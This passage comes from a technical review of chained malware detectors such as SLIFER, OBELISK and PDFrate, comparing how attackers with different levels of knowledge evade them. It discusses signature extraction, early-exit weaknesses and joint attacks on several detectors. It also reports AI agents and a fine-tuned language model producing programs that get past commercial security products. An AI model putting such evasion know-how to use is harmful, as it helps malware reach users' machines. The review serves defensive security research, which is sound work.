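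The ranking also depends on how the chain treats crashes. If crashes count as malicious, SLIFER detects 93% of the samples from the first attack at the original thresholds. Detection falls to 89% without the signatures and to 76% without Nebula. Under this rule, removing Nebula lowers detection more than removing the signatures in all four tests. Much of the last stage's apparent weakness therefore comes from letting unanalysed files through, which is hard to avoid because many benign files also crash.

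Tuning the thresholds raised detection by only two points. The attacker had prepared the samples against the trees' old threshold, and targeting the new one might well have cancelled that gain. The signatures had a similar advantage because the attack did not try to avoid them. Ponte and colleagues later found that the signatures stopped far fewer samples when attackers knew what they were.

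## OBELISK: attackers who know part of the chain

The researchers who attacked SLIFER tried to fool only its trees. An attacker who also knows the signatures, or has a copy of the exact model, could prepare better samples. In September 2026 Ponte and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps against OBELISK, a successor to SLIFER. They built 37 versions, tuned each to flag about 1% of benign files, and attacked them all. The version closest to the any-alarm rule was usually the hardest to evade, but it was also by far the slowest. The faster versions can pass a file as benign before running every detector, and in some of them an attacker who fools the trees evades the whole chain.

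### Two thresholds instead of one

OBELISK has the same stages as SLIFER except MalConv: signatures, then the EMBER trees, then Nebula with its emulator. It also has a list of fingerprints of 2,648 Windows system files alongside the signatures, and any file on the list passes at once. In the standard version, this list is the only exception to the any-alarm rule. Attackers can hardly exploit it, because changing a file changes its fingerprint.

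In the standard version, the trees can block a file but not accept it, so every file they don't block goes on to the emulator, including nearly every benign program. In the other 36 versions, the trees can also accept files. They give each file a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that it is malware, and the designer picks a small number δ. The chain accepts the file if the score is δ or less and blocks it if the score is 1 − δ or more. Only files with scores in between go to Nebula, whose verdict is final.

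Ponte and colleagues tried twelve values of δ, from 0.0001 to 0.03728. The table gives worked examples for five scores at the smallest, a middle and the largest of these values.

| Score from the trees | δ = 0.0001 | δ = 0.00316 | δ = 0.03728 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Emulate | Accept | Accept |
| 0.02 | Emulate | Emulate | Accept |
| 0.50 | Emulate | Emulate | Emulate |
| 0.98 | Emulate | Emulate | Block |
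| 0.998 | Emulate | Block | Block |

These versions break the any-alarm rule in two ways. In the top rows, a file can exit early as benign. In the bottom rows, where δ is small, Nebula can pass a file even when the trees rate it 99.8% likely to be malware. A small δ almost eliminates early benign exits, but it also removes most of the trees' ability to raise an alarm.

The versions also differ in their training data. A stage that receives only the files left over from earlier stages could be trained on those files alone, which saves time.

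| Version | Early benign exit | Files for training the trees | Reports for training Nebula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV1 | Yes | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV2 | Yes | 79,319 | 67,611 |
| OBV3 | Yes | 79,319 | 59,461 at the smallest δ, 3,373 at the largest |

The idea of training only on files that earlier stages leave undecided comes from the group's 2025 study of rule-based detection. In that study, Ponte and colleagues removed every training file that the signatures or a list of known benign files already recognised. The signatures caught 24% of the malware from the training period and 34% of newer malware. At a false positive rate of about 1%, a chain whose trees were trained only on the remaining files did about as well as trees trained on everything, and better on newer files.

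The chains in that study also caught more altered malware. But the researchers compared chains with signatures to single models without them, so the signatures may explain the entire improvement. OBELISK is a better test because all its versions have signatures. In OBELISK, training on less data did not improve robustness, and OBV3, which takes this idea furthest, was the easiest family to evade.

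### What the early exit saves

Feature extraction takes about 0.26 seconds per file and emulation about 8.1 seconds. On the test set, where only about half the files were benign, the standard version averaged at least 4 seconds per file. Most of the other versions needed about a tenth of that. The signatures settled about 13% of the test files. In versions with an early exit, the trees settled roughly another 80%, so few files reached the emulator. In the standard version, about 47% of the correct verdicts had to come from Nebula.

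Emulation also takes up most of the training time. The standard version, OBV1 and OBV2 each took 100 hours or more to train. A machine that emulates one file at a time needs about 152 hours to produce 67,611 reports, but less than eight hours for 3,373. OBV3 therefore saves a lot of time only when δ is large, since at the smallest δ it still needs 59,461 reports, or about 134 hours of emulation.

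The version that needs the least computation, OBV3 with the largest δ, detected about 96% of the malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. SLIFER detected 89% of nearly the same malware at a false positive rate of 6.4%. Some of that improvement is surely real, since OBELISK omits MalConv and the signatures that had flagged benign training files. However, Ponte and colleagues left out files that crashed the analysis, which SLIFER had to accept or block. They also chose each version's final threshold using its results on the test files, so the false positive rate might exceed 1% on new benign files.

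Still, the early exit barely reduces detection of ordinary malware, so a designer who considered only accuracy and speed would choose it.

### Four levels of attacker knowledge

Ponte and colleagues defined four attackers to test the versions against. All four want to get working malware past the chain and can alter files in the same ways, differing only in what they know.

| What the attacker knows | What the attacker prepares samples against |
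|---|---|
| Nothing about the chain | A public model that resembles the trees |
| The signatures | The signatures and the public model |
| The trees | OBELISK's own trees |
| The signatures and the trees | Both |

None of the attackers knows the thresholds or anything about Nebula. Those who have the trees must guess a suitable threshold from other data.

The researchers took 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven types, and altered each file in several ways. They counted a file as missed if any of its altered versions got past the chain. This test is strict because it assumes the attacker always picks a version that works.

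Samples transferred to the whole chain more often as the attacker's knowledge increased from the first level to the fourth. Samples tuned against the real components fit the target better than those tuned against a stand-in. The standard version was the most robust at nearly every level, and tied with the other leading versions against attackers who knew only the trees. OBV1 and OBV2 were the next most robust, at middle values of δ.

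Attackers can obtain this kind of knowledge because vendors put part of their detection on the customer's computer. For example, Apple's *Understand how XProtect works* confirms that the Mac's built-in antivirus uses signatures, and The Eclectic Light Company's *How XProtect’s detection rules have changed 2019-25* (2025) found 372 of them in a text file that comes with the system.

Attackers have studied machine-learning models on customers' computers as well. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) describes how security researchers worked out which properties a commercial neural network relied on. They reported getting about 85% of the malicious files they tested past it, while the vendor measured 50% in its own tests. The centre advised developers to keep using signatures and other rules alongside machine learning.

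The last stage is easier to hide from attackers. Microsoft says its Defender antivirus runs small models on the user's computer that classify files within milliseconds, and runs suspicious files in isolation on Microsoft's servers. According to Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018), those servers ran about 30 models, most updated daily, so even a stolen copy would soon be out of date.

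This division of labour makes the fourth attacker, who knows both the signatures and the trees, especially relevant. Ponte and colleagues point out that malware that gets past the local stages may have time to do its damage before the server returns a verdict. Defender prevents this for some suspicious files by holding them until the server answers, but files that don't look suspicious can still run in the meantime.

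### What secret signatures are worth

The signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks on the standard version when attackers did not know the signatures, and about 25% when they did. Whether attackers also knew the trees made little difference in either case.

The 75% is surprisingly high for 236 signatures that settled only 13% of the ordinary test files. Even if every file they settled was malicious, the signatures would recognise only about 28% of unaltered malware. Many of the attacks they stopped must therefore have carried traces of the alteration that happened to match a signature, as some had with SLIFER. Attackers who know the signatures can avoid leaving such traces, and the signatures then stop about the same share of attacks as they would of unaltered malware.

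So secrecy seems to have protected OBELISK mainly from attackers who accidentally revealed themselves. This is useful because many attackers are careless, but it is different from recognising the malware. The remaining 25% is not safe either. The attack program in the 2025 study could not remove the patterns that signatures recognised in the original malware, but people who write their own malware can change them.

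OBELISK's signatures were never secret, since they all came from public collections. One of these belongs to the security company Elastic, which publishes every rule and signature that its computer security product uses. Elastic argues in *Continued leadership in open and transparent security* that attackers will get the detection logic whatever a vendor does, either by extracting it from the product or by trial and error. It prefers to target behaviour that attackers find hard to avoid and to back each rule with further layers of protection.

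Measurements support Elastic's point about trial and error. *Signature Knowledge Shielding* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several programs that use only a scanner's verdicts to look for the parts of a file that signatures depend on. Against ClamAV, an open-source antivirus product, the most efficient program needed about 54 scans per file on average. An attacker with a private copy of the scanner can run that many without anyone noticing.

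Their defence is a small any-alarm chain. It adds a second set of approximate signatures and flags a file as malicious if either set matches. The second set is meant to make it harder for an attacker to tell which signature caused a verdict. It raised the average number of scans an attack needed from 54 to about 15,000, while flagging fewer than 0.1% of the files that ClamAV had passed.

Yang and colleagues claim only to make extraction harder. Even that benefit is narrower than the averages suggest, because they measured it on 500 files that the added signatures were known to cover. Those signatures matched 96% of the malware in the training data but less than 2% of the newest malware in the test set. For most new samples, an attacker would therefore see the original scanner's answers unaltered.

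### How one fooled detector decides for all

Suppose an attacker alters a malicious file so that the trees' score for it drops from 0.99 to 0.03. In the standard version, the trees don't flag the file, but it still has to get past Nebula. With δ at 0.03728, the chain accepts the file immediately, without running the later detector, which might have recognised it easily. With δ at 0.00316, the file goes to the emulator, and the attacker would have to reduce the score to about a tenth of its new value to avoid that.

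Ponte and colleagues saw this happen with OBV3 at the largest δ, where many of the successful attacks ended at the trees. An attacker doesn't need to know that the exit exists, because anyone attacking the trees naturally tries to lower their score, and a low enough score triggers the exit.

OBV1 and OBV2 were most robust at middle values of δ, around 0.003 to 0.005, and OBV3 at 0.003. The bottom rows of the earlier table suggest why the smallest δ was not the safest. With a tiny δ, an attacker no longer has to fool the trees thoroughly, because a score of 0.99 already sends the file to Nebula, the weaker detector. Nebula is then the only real obstacle. A large δ is also less safe, because it lets attackers skip Nebula.

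A designer could avoid this compromise by choosing the two thresholds separately. The upper one could be an ordinary alarm threshold, perhaps 0.9, and the lower one could stay close to zero. The trees could then still block files, and only files that look extremely benign would skip emulation. Ponte and colleagues tied both thresholds to the same δ, so their results don't show how well separate thresholds would work.

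Nebula's weakness is typical of behavioural models, which tend to be less accurate overall than static ones. But in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification*, the dynamic models perfectly separated 69% of malware families from benign programs, while the static models did so for only 36%. A behavioural stage can be less accurate on average and still be the best detector for particular families, which is a good reason to run it on files that the trees would label benign.

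### A last stage with too little to learn from

In OBV3 with the largest δ, Nebula stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the signatures and the trees. It was trained on 3,373 reports, very few for a neural network with 5.6 million parameters.

The selection of those reports probably made matters worse. OBV3 trains Nebula only on files that the trees could not classify with confidence, which leaves out typical malware. The selection does no harm on ordinary files, because those that reach Nebula resemble the ones it trained on. But an attacker can alter typical malware until the trees no longer classify it with confidence. The file then reaches Nebula still behaving like typical malware, and Nebula's training included little of that behaviour.

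Better training methods might help, but they would not necessarily save time. Trizna and colleagues found that Nebula could do as well with labels for a fifth of its training reports if it first learned from the rest without labels. Someone would still have to emulate all the files to produce those reports.

Nebula contributed only marginally to OBELISK's defence, even when trained on all the reports. Much of the standard version's advantage came from signatures that the attackers didn't know and from trees that could still flag a file on their own, so the advantage doesn't prove that emulation stops most attacks.

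Watching programs on the user's own computer would avoid the wait for emulation, but models trained on reports from isolated runs perform much worse there. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* reports that such models detected about 95% of malware in isolated test environments but about 17% on users' machines. Training on data from users' machines raised the latter rate to about 49%, still too low for a last line of defence.

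### Attacks that slow the chain

Attacks made OBELISK slower even when they failed. Altered files tend to be larger, so feature extraction takes longer. More importantly, a file that would have matched a signature within hundredths of a second may now get past both early stages and need emulation. Even if Nebula then catches it, the file has taken more than 8 seconds to process. Processing 10,000 such files would occupy one machine for about 23 hours.

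In the standard version, every file that gets past the first two stages causes this delay. With an early exit, an altered file passes quickly if the trees classify it as benign with high confidence, but takes longer to scan if their confidence is low. Average scanning time is therefore a poor measure of how well such a chain resists attacks, because a very successful attack may hardly change it.

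Other systems that stop early when they are confident show the same side effect. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that ordinary attacks meant to make language models misclassify text also slowed models with early exits. Attacks designed to cause delay slowed such models by up to five times. The possible slowdown in OBELISK is larger, since emulation takes about 30 times as long as feature extraction. Ponte and colleagues have not yet tested whether attackers could deliberately overload the emulator, but they plan to study it. A defender should still decide in advance what happens when the queue is full, because letting files through unexamined would create another early exit.

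### Choosing a version

Ponte and colleagues turn their results into four guidelines.

| Situation | Recommended version | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No single priority | OBV3, δ = 0.00316 | Not the best on any measure |
| Little computing power for training or scanning | OBV3, δ = 0.03728 | An attacker can pass by fooling the trees alone |
| Plenty of computing power for training, little for scanning | OBV1, δ = 0.00316 | 100 hours or more of training |
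| Detection and robustness matter most, and users can wait | Standard | Several seconds per file |

The first recommendation is reasonable if all the drawbacks count equally. That version's detection rate under attack was, on average, less than 10% below the standard version's. But for most defenders who expect attacks, OBV1 looks like the better default. It scans quickly and is nearly as robust as the standard version, and its main drawback is the time needed for training, which happens away from users. Emulation is also easy to divide among machines, and ten would produce the 67,611 reports in about 15 hours. A company can keep old reports and emulate only new files when it retrains.

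The standard version suits places where few new programs arrive and a mistake would do serious damage, such as the control room of a power station. The second recommendation is harder to justify for a security product, because a chain that stops almost nothing once the trees have failed adds little protection beyond the trees and signatures themselves.

### Attacks that nobody tried on OBELISK

All these robustness figures are upper bounds. Ponte and colleagues prepared samples against the first stages, or stand-ins for them, and then checked whether the samples also got past the complete chain. They did not adjust any sample in response to the complete chain's verdicts, because each attempt could mean waiting for the emulator. A few hundred attempts at 8.4 seconds each would take most of an hour for one file. That is too slow for a study of 700 files and 37 versions, but it would hardly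 deter a criminal with one valuable piece of malware. Attacks on several detectors at once, such as *MultiEvasion*, remove the protection a chain gets when attackers must rely on samples made for one detector also fooling the others.

The researchers did not attack Nebula either, since they found no stable public tools for doing so. They argue that attackers gain most from fooling the static stages, because Nebula rarely stops what gets past them. This argument is convincing for OBV3 with the largest δ, but less so for the standard version, where Nebula examines every file that the other stages let through. An attacker who could reliably fool Nebula as well would get past the whole chain.

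The tests also did not cover two easier ways to evade the chain. The study did not separately examine how well OBELISK detects obfuscated malware. The winners of Microsoft's 2020 contest used obfuscation to get their remaining samples past PEberus. The study also left out files that crash the analysis, which made up about half of the altered samples that passed SLIFER.

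## MultiEvasion: attacks aimed at every detector at once

The researchers who attacked OBELISK targeted only its first stages, but someone who knows every detector in a chain can target all of them together. *MultiEvasion* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested this on small groups of detectors that read raw bytes. Samples made to fool one of two detectors almost never fooled both, but samples made to fool both did so 99.5% of the time. Against three detectors, the success rate fell to 18–24%.

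### Why a known chain can be beaten

An attacker can treat a chain with fixed members and thresholds as a single classifier, because it takes a file and returns one verdict. The chain accepts the files that all its members accept, so adding a detector can shrink that set but never enlarge it. The set can't become empty, because a usable chain has to accept nearly all benign programs. Malware can evade the chain only if the set still contains a working sample.

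Perfect static detection is impossible, so a static chain must make some mistakes. This alone doesn't prove that malware can pass, because the mistakes could all be false alarms, as they are when a chain blocks every file. But a chain that blocks only 1% of benign programs accepts an enormous variety of files, and malware authors can imitate any of them. Unless someone has proved otherwise, a defender should assume that some working version of the malware would pass.

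Finding a version that gets past every detector can take an impractical number of attempts. Suppose one alteration in a hundred gets a program past any given detector, and three detectors err independently. An attacker who tries alterations blindly needs 100 attempts on average to get past one detector and a million to get past all three.

Stopping at the first alarm lets a chain reject malware quickly, but it also shortens an attacker's search. In the earlier example, signatures took 0.01 seconds per file, a static model 0.26 and emulation 8.1. Of a million files, only about 10,000 would reach the second stage and 100 the third, so an attacker with a private copy of the chain could test them all in under four hours on one machine. Producing the files and checking that they still work would take extra time.

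An attacker who sees how each detector responds could evade them one at a time, in about 300 attempts, if evading one never undid the progress made on another. Real searches probably take between 300 and a million attempts, depending on how often a change that evades one detector triggers another. The number also depends on what the attacker can see. If the chain reveals only its final verdict, the attacker can't tell a file that evades two of the three detectors from one that evades none.

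Attackers will put more effort into evading a chain when they expect to gain more from it. A file that passes a fixed chain will pass on every computer that uses the same chain, until someone updates the chain. Choosing the detectors at random from a pool makes success less certain, but an attacker can still prepare a file against every detector in the pool.

### Two detectors, then three

Liu and colleagues trained their detectors on 1,400 Windows programs, half of them malicious, and used 200 other malicious programs for white-box attacks. Three of the detectors were MalConv, FireEyeNet and AvastNet, the last two based on designs from the security companies FireEye and Avast. In the main tests, all of them read only about the first 100 kilobytes of a file. An attack succeeded only if every detector in the group called the altered file benign, the same condition a file must meet to pass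 an any-alarm chain.

| Detectors the samples were made to fool | Detectors they had to pass | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | MalConv | over 99% |
| MalConv | MalConv and FireEyeNet | 5.6% |
| MalConv and FireEyeNet | The same two | 99.5% |
| MalConv and ResNet18 | The same two | 96.4% |
| MalConv, FireEyeNet and AvastNet | The same three | 24.4% |

In the second row, about 11 of the 200 files got past both detectors. In the third, all but one did. Transfer was much lower here than the 28% that Crawford and colleagues measured from MalConv to the EMBER trees, yet the second detector stopped almost nothing once the attacker targeted it too. Low transfer shows that samples made to fool one detector rarely fool a second by accident. It is weak evidence that a chain will stop an attacker who is trying to fool both, but most of the favourable results for chains so far rely on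 low transfer.

The third detector, AvastNet, helped much more. One version of the attack got 18.3% of the files past all three detectors, and a slower, more thorough version got 24.4%. Stopping three quarters of the samples is a fairly good result against an attacker who knows everything about the chain. But Liu and colleagues report no attack on AvastNet alone, so the improvement may come from AvastNet itself rather than from using three detectors.

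Salman and colleagues left open whether an attacker has to change a file more to fool several detectors. In this experiment, the attacker clearly did. The joint attacks succeeded most often when the attacker could change the largest share of the file. With half that allowance, success against three detectors fell to 2% or less. The best attacks on MalConv alone still succeeded at least 90% of the time with an eighth of the largest allowance. A check for tampering might therefore catch many of the samples that fool three detectors, though an attacker who knew about the check would try to fool it too.

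Preparing a sample took longer with each added detector, but even with three, the faster version of the attack needed no more than a few minutes per file on one desktop computer. A real attacker would find getting hold of the detectors harder than preparing the samples.

Liu and colleagues also paired MalConv with ResNet18, which treats a file as an image. This pair was harder to fool than MalConv and FireEyeNet, but the attack still succeeded 96.4% of the time. Both models start from the same bytes, so the difference between them is fairly superficial, and both had done badly on robustness in EXE-Bench.

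These results are much weaker evidence about a chain like PEberus or SLIFER. Liu and colleagues included no signatures, no dynamic stage and no trees that use EMBER features, and they did not test a black-box attacker. They left out packed programs, whose contents are compressed or disguised until they run. They checked that their kinds of alteration were harmless on ordinary software, but did not report running all the altered malware. They also gave no false positive rate for the combined detectors, so nobody can tell whether the group of three would have been usable.

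*MultiEvasion* predicts that a chain will do better if its detectors use different features, read more of each file and include dynamic analysis. Its attack was less effective when the detectors read more bytes. Behavioural detectors can also be evaded. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) fooled two of them up to 99% of the time in an isolated test environment, and 89% of the altered samples kept their original behaviour. But neither team had to fool a static and a behavioural detector with the same file, as an attacker must to get past SLIFER or the standard version of OBELISK.

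### Weak defences for image classifiers

Image-recognition researchers had reached a similar conclusion five years before *MultiEvasion*. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. In the test closest to a malware chain, they combined three detectors of altered images that other researchers had designed separately, and rejected an image if any detector raised an alarm. The attacker knew all about the defence.

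He and colleagues measured how much the attacker had to change a picture, expressed as the total difference in its pixels. Without the detectors, the attacker needed an average change of 0.11 to make the classifier mislabel a picture. With all three detectors, the average rose to 0.18, about 60% more, but people still could not see the change.

They suspected that transfer made the attacker's job easier, and measured it by attacking each detector separately.

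| Images made to fool | Also fooled detector A | Also fooled detector B | Also fooled detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | – | 43% | 96% |
| Detector B | 51% | – | 92% |
| Detector C | 21% | 18% | – |

Detector C added little to a chain that already had A or B, because nearly everything that fooled either of them also fooled C. Such transfer is a reasonable explanation for this result, but it can't fully explain why joint attacks succeed, since Liu and colleagues' attack worked almost every time on a pair of detectors with very little transfer between them.

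He and colleagues also attacked two defences whose parts were meant to compensate for each other's weaknesses. One runs the same classifier on a picture and on simplified copies of it, and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. On handwritten digits, fooling the whole defence took a 23% larger change than fooling its strongest part. On small photographs, it took a smaller change (0.60) than fooling the strongest part (0.95). An any-alarm chain can't be easier to fool than the member that is hardest to fool, but this defence could be, because it checked whether the answers agreed and an attacker could make them agree on a wrong answer.

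The image results apply only partly to malware. Someone attacking an image classifier usually wants the change to be invisible, while a malware author hardly cares how different the file looks, so a rise from 0.11 to 0.18 would not bother them. But altered malware has to keep working. The image results show how little an any-alarm rule may add against an informed attacker, but they don't measure how hard it is to find altered malware that still works and evades every detector.

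*ATHENA* (2020) agrees that two or three weak defences are unlikely to work against every kind of attacker, but argues that a large and varied collection can, because its members make up for each other's failures. Each member learns from pictures transformed in a different way, and the system combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. The argument is plausible, but an any-alarm chain that copied this design would take on the false alarms of every member.

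A defence's early success is also a poor guide to whether it will keep working. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis showed more than thirty published defences for image classifiers to be ineffective.

### Groups of hardened detectors for Android

The members of these groups may have been too weak. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, tested groups with stronger members on Android malware. They hardened neural networks by including altered malware in the training, then compared a single hardened network with groups of them. In one group, the training also encouraged the members to differ. They attacked each defence with 26 methods, using 800 malicious apps from an older collection and 800 from 2017. The table gives detection rates before and after the strongest attack, in which the attacker combined several methods and had full knowledge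 of the defence.

| Defence | Older apps, before | Older apps, after | 2017 apps, before | 2017 apps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 96.6% | 0% | 97.8% | 0.6% |
| One hardened network | 98.4% | 63.1% | 98.8% | 19.1% |
| Group of hardened networks | 98.4% | 36.1% | 98.3% | 36.5% |
| Group trained to differ | 98.3% | 51.0% | 98.1% | 30.1% |

Hardening the networks improved detection in every case. Grouping the hardened networks lowered detection on the older apps and raised it on the newer ones, where even the best result missed almost two thirds of the malware. Li and Li conclude that a group improves robustness when its members are already robust enough, but its value is unpredictable when they are weak. The groups also raised more false alarms. On the 2017 apps, they wrongly flagged 4.3% and 3.7% of benign apps, compared with 2.1% for the single hardened network and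 0.5% for the ordinary network.

These groups took a weighted average of the networks' outputs instead of using the any-alarm rule, so one badly fooled network could outweigh others that still recognised the malware. An any-alarm chain of the same networks would have caught at least as many of these files, because a file that every member scores as benign also has a benign average. It would presumably also have raised more false alarms, and an attacker who knew the rule would have prepared different samples. The drop to 36% therefore suggests that weak members can undermine a group that averages its outputs, but it doesn't measure how well a chain would perform.

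Li and Li then sent 800 altered apps to VirusTotal, whose engines the attack had not targeted. Before the attack, only about 1% of the apps were flagged by fewer than 24 of the service's more than 70 engines. Afterwards, most were flagged by fewer than 25. However, the attack did not evade the service "thoroughly", and a chain that blocks a file if any one engine flags it would have been much less affected than the engine counts suggest.

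The altered apps may not have been much use to an attacker. Li and Li tried to run ten of them, but two can't be counted because they didn't run even in their original form. Of the other eight, three ran, two installed but failed to run, and three could not be installed. Eight apps are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but if most of the 800 altered apps were also broken, the experiment greatly overstates the threat from working malware.

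*PAD* (2023) later reported that the single hardened network also fails against an attack that repeatedly combines several methods, although it resists many others. *PAD* pairs a malware detector with a second detector that looks for signs of alteration, and trains both together against strong attacks. The pair kept its accuracy above 83.45% against 27 attacks and lost less than 2.16 percentage points when there was no attack.

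That is a better result than Li and Li's, and it fits their view that the members have to be robust first. But the small loss of accuracy hides a larger problem with false alarms. In one of the two test collections, the pair's malware detector alone wrongly flagged 8.6% of benign apps and an ordinary network flagged 2.7%, both too high for Microsoft's contest.

### Whether AI makes the search cheaper

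These attacks take mostly skilled work rather than computing time, and AI could reduce the amount of work needed. Liu and colleagues needed minutes of computing time per file, but they had access to the detectors' internals and knew how to write the attack. The winners of Microsoft's 2020 contest took about a month to get every file past PEberus.

An early figure comes from Kyle Avery of the security company Outflank, who trained an openly available language model to produce malware that evades a commercial security product. Windows Central reported in 2025 that the model succeeded about 8% of the time, so an attacker who kept trying would need 12 or 13 attempts on average. The training cost $1,500 to $1,600 and took about three months of Avery's time, which was the larger investment.

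By November 2026 attackers could skip that training. *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, cheap AI models against six commercial security products. Each model had to write a program that would run a given piece of malicious code on a protected Windows computer. The models worked as agents, writing a program, seeing the result and revising it for up to ten rounds. In 71 of 90 runs, the agent produced a program that ran the code without the product stopping it. Most of the successful runs took less than an hour, and stronger models would probably do better.

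Yuan and colleagues tested installed products on running computers, which makes their result more realistic than an attack on research models. Their scoring somewhat favors the attacker, because they counted a run as a success even if the product raised an alert, as long as it did not stop the program. Under the any-alarm rule, that alert would have blocked the program. The agents also faced one product at a time, so the 79% success rate doesn't show how often a single program would get past two.

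In their experiments, detailed feedback about what had gone wrong helped the agents improve, while a bare pass or fail did not. A chain that reports only its final verdict therefore withholds information that would help an attacker. This protection is limited, because an attacker with a private copy of the detectors can see everything. Ceschin and Botacin also had only yes-or-no answers from PEberus, and they still got all 50 samples past it.

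The closest test of AI against a defence it knows comes from image recognition. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 working implementations of published defences, gave AI agents the description and code of each, and asked them to produce images that fool it. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the agents together broke 37% of these defences, and 87% of a set rewritten as exercises for students. Models improved quickly, from 13% of the real defences for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 30% for the later Claude Opus 4. Both models are now old, so 37% is best read as a lower limit on what AI can do. Much of the difficulty lay in working with untidy research code, and a joint attack on several malware detectors also takes a lot of this sort of work.

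*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. The agency said that AI makes attackers faster and more persistent and lowers their costs, though the weaknesses they exploit are not new. In its annual review, the agency also expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without changing attackers' goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

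AI seems very likely to reduce the effort of attacking a known chain of several malware detectors, but how much is unknown because none of this evidence includes an AI agent doing so. The 18% to 24% that Liu and colleagues achieved against three detectors came from one research team's first attempt in 2022, and a designer should allow for later attackers doing better with help from AI.

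## Two other uses of disagreement: an "uncertain" verdict and detectors trained to differ

The any-alarm rule blocks a file whenever its detectors disagree. Two systems use varied detectors in other ways. *When a Tree Falls* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2016) proposed a third verdict, "uncertain", for files that split the vote. This verdict exposed most of the attacks that existed in 2016, but it only helps if someone examines the uncertain files. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) puts differently trained models in a sequence where one of them gives the final verdict. It won a contest, though its rule for reaching a verdict is closer to the any-alarm rule than it first appears.

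### Measuring how far a vote is split

Smutz and Stavrou started from PDFrate, a random forest that detects malicious PDF documents using 202 features of their structure and metadata. Each tree learns from its own random selection of training files and features. PDFrate's score is the share of trees that vote "malicious", and a score above 50% normally raises an alarm.

On a document that resembles the training files, nearly all the trees vote the same way. On an unfamiliar document, each tree has to extrapolate from different examples, so the votes scatter. Smutz and Stavrou therefore treat a split vote as a sign that the forest can't judge the document. They measure the mutual agreement of the trees as

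A = 2 × |v − 0.5|,

where v is the share of "malicious" votes. A is 100% when the vote is unanimous and 0% when it is evenly split. If A is below a chosen threshold, usually 50%, the document is uncertain. This covers scores between 25% and 75%. With 20 trees, the verdicts would be as follows.

| "Malicious" votes out of 20 | Mutual agreement | Majority rule | With an "uncertain" verdict | Any-alarm rule |
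|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| 3 | 70% | Benign | Benign | Malicious |
| 8 | 20% | Benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
| 14 | 40% | Malicious | Uncertain | Malicious |
| 18 | 80% | Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |

Blocking every uncertain document is equivalent to lowering the alarm threshold from 50% to 25%, and letting them all through is equivalent to raising it to 75%. The extra verdict is useful only if uncertain documents are handled differently, such as by running them in isolation or having an analyst review them. Smutz and Stavrou recommend this, though they expect some operators to just move the threshold. OBELISK's faster versions similarly send files with middling scores to the emulator, and they have the same weakness as this method, since a malicious file that scores low enough avoids further inspection.

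### The work for analysts

Smutz and Stavrou tested the method on 100,000 PDFs from the web and email traffic of a real network. Antivirus scans months later identified 273 of them as malicious. The table compares PDFrate trained on three sets of documents.

| Training documents | Benign, uncertain | Benign, flagged | Malicious, uncertain | Malicious, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from a public collection | 1,611 | 40 | 19 | 254 |
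| The same 10,000 plus 200 from the network | 209 | 12 | 21 | 252 |
| More than 100,000 from a university's collection | 455 | 55 | 0 | 273 |

None of the three called a malicious document benign. With the public training set, 1.6% of all documents received an "uncertain" verdict. At ten minutes each, an analyst would need about 270 hours to review them.

The 200 extra documents cut that to about 38 hours. Smutz and Stavrou had set aside another 10,000 documents from the same network and picked the 200 that scored above 25%. Adding all 10,000 to the training set instead worked only slightly better, leaving 182 benign documents uncertain. This may be the most useful result in the paper, because labelling 200 documents takes a few days, far less time than labelling 10,000. Choosing documents by score also gives attackers some idea of which files will end up in the training set. Smutz and Stavrou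 saw no obvious way to exploit that but did not test it.

### Attacks on PDFrate

To test the method against evasion, Smutz and Stavrou reused attacks from earlier studies. One set altered 100 malicious documents, all of which PDFrate had confidently flagged in their original form. The table shows how many of the altered versions got through when PDFrate used the public training set.

| What the attacker knew | Benign under the majority rule | Benign with an "uncertain" verdict | Uncertain | Flagged |
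|---|---|---|---|---|
| The features | 72 | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| The features and the type of model | 85 | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| The features and the training data | 74 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| All three | 95 | 33 | 67 | 0 |

Almost none of the altered documents were flagged outright, so nearly all the protection depends on what happens to the uncertain ones. The 33% comes from an attacker who knew everything about the forest but used an attack that predated the "uncertain" verdict and that nobody had adapted to it. It therefore doesn't show how often an attacker who knew the method would succeed.

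Attacks that needed little knowledge of PDFrate did better. Of 300 documents, 100 for each of three kinds of attack, 200 passed as benign. With the university's training set, only 81 passed. All 81 used the same kind of attack, which put the malware in a part of the file that PDFrate never examined. The trees can't disagree about something that none of their features describe. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, reports that detectors varied in which of these three attacks they handled well, and that none could stop all three. This again favours chaining detectors that examine different things.

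A wider uncertain range catches more attacks and creates more work. The next table covers the university's training set and an attacker who knew the features and the type of model.

| Agreement required | Scores that count as uncertain | Benign documents uncertain | Altered malware passed as benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 0% | 84% |
| 30% | 35–65% | 0.26% | 12% |
| 50% | 25–75% | 0.46% | 7% |
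| 80% | 10–90% | 1.27% | 0% |

The trade-off in the last row may be less favorable than it looks, because the attacker used the same altered documents throughout. An attacker who knew about the wider range would have aimed for a lower score.

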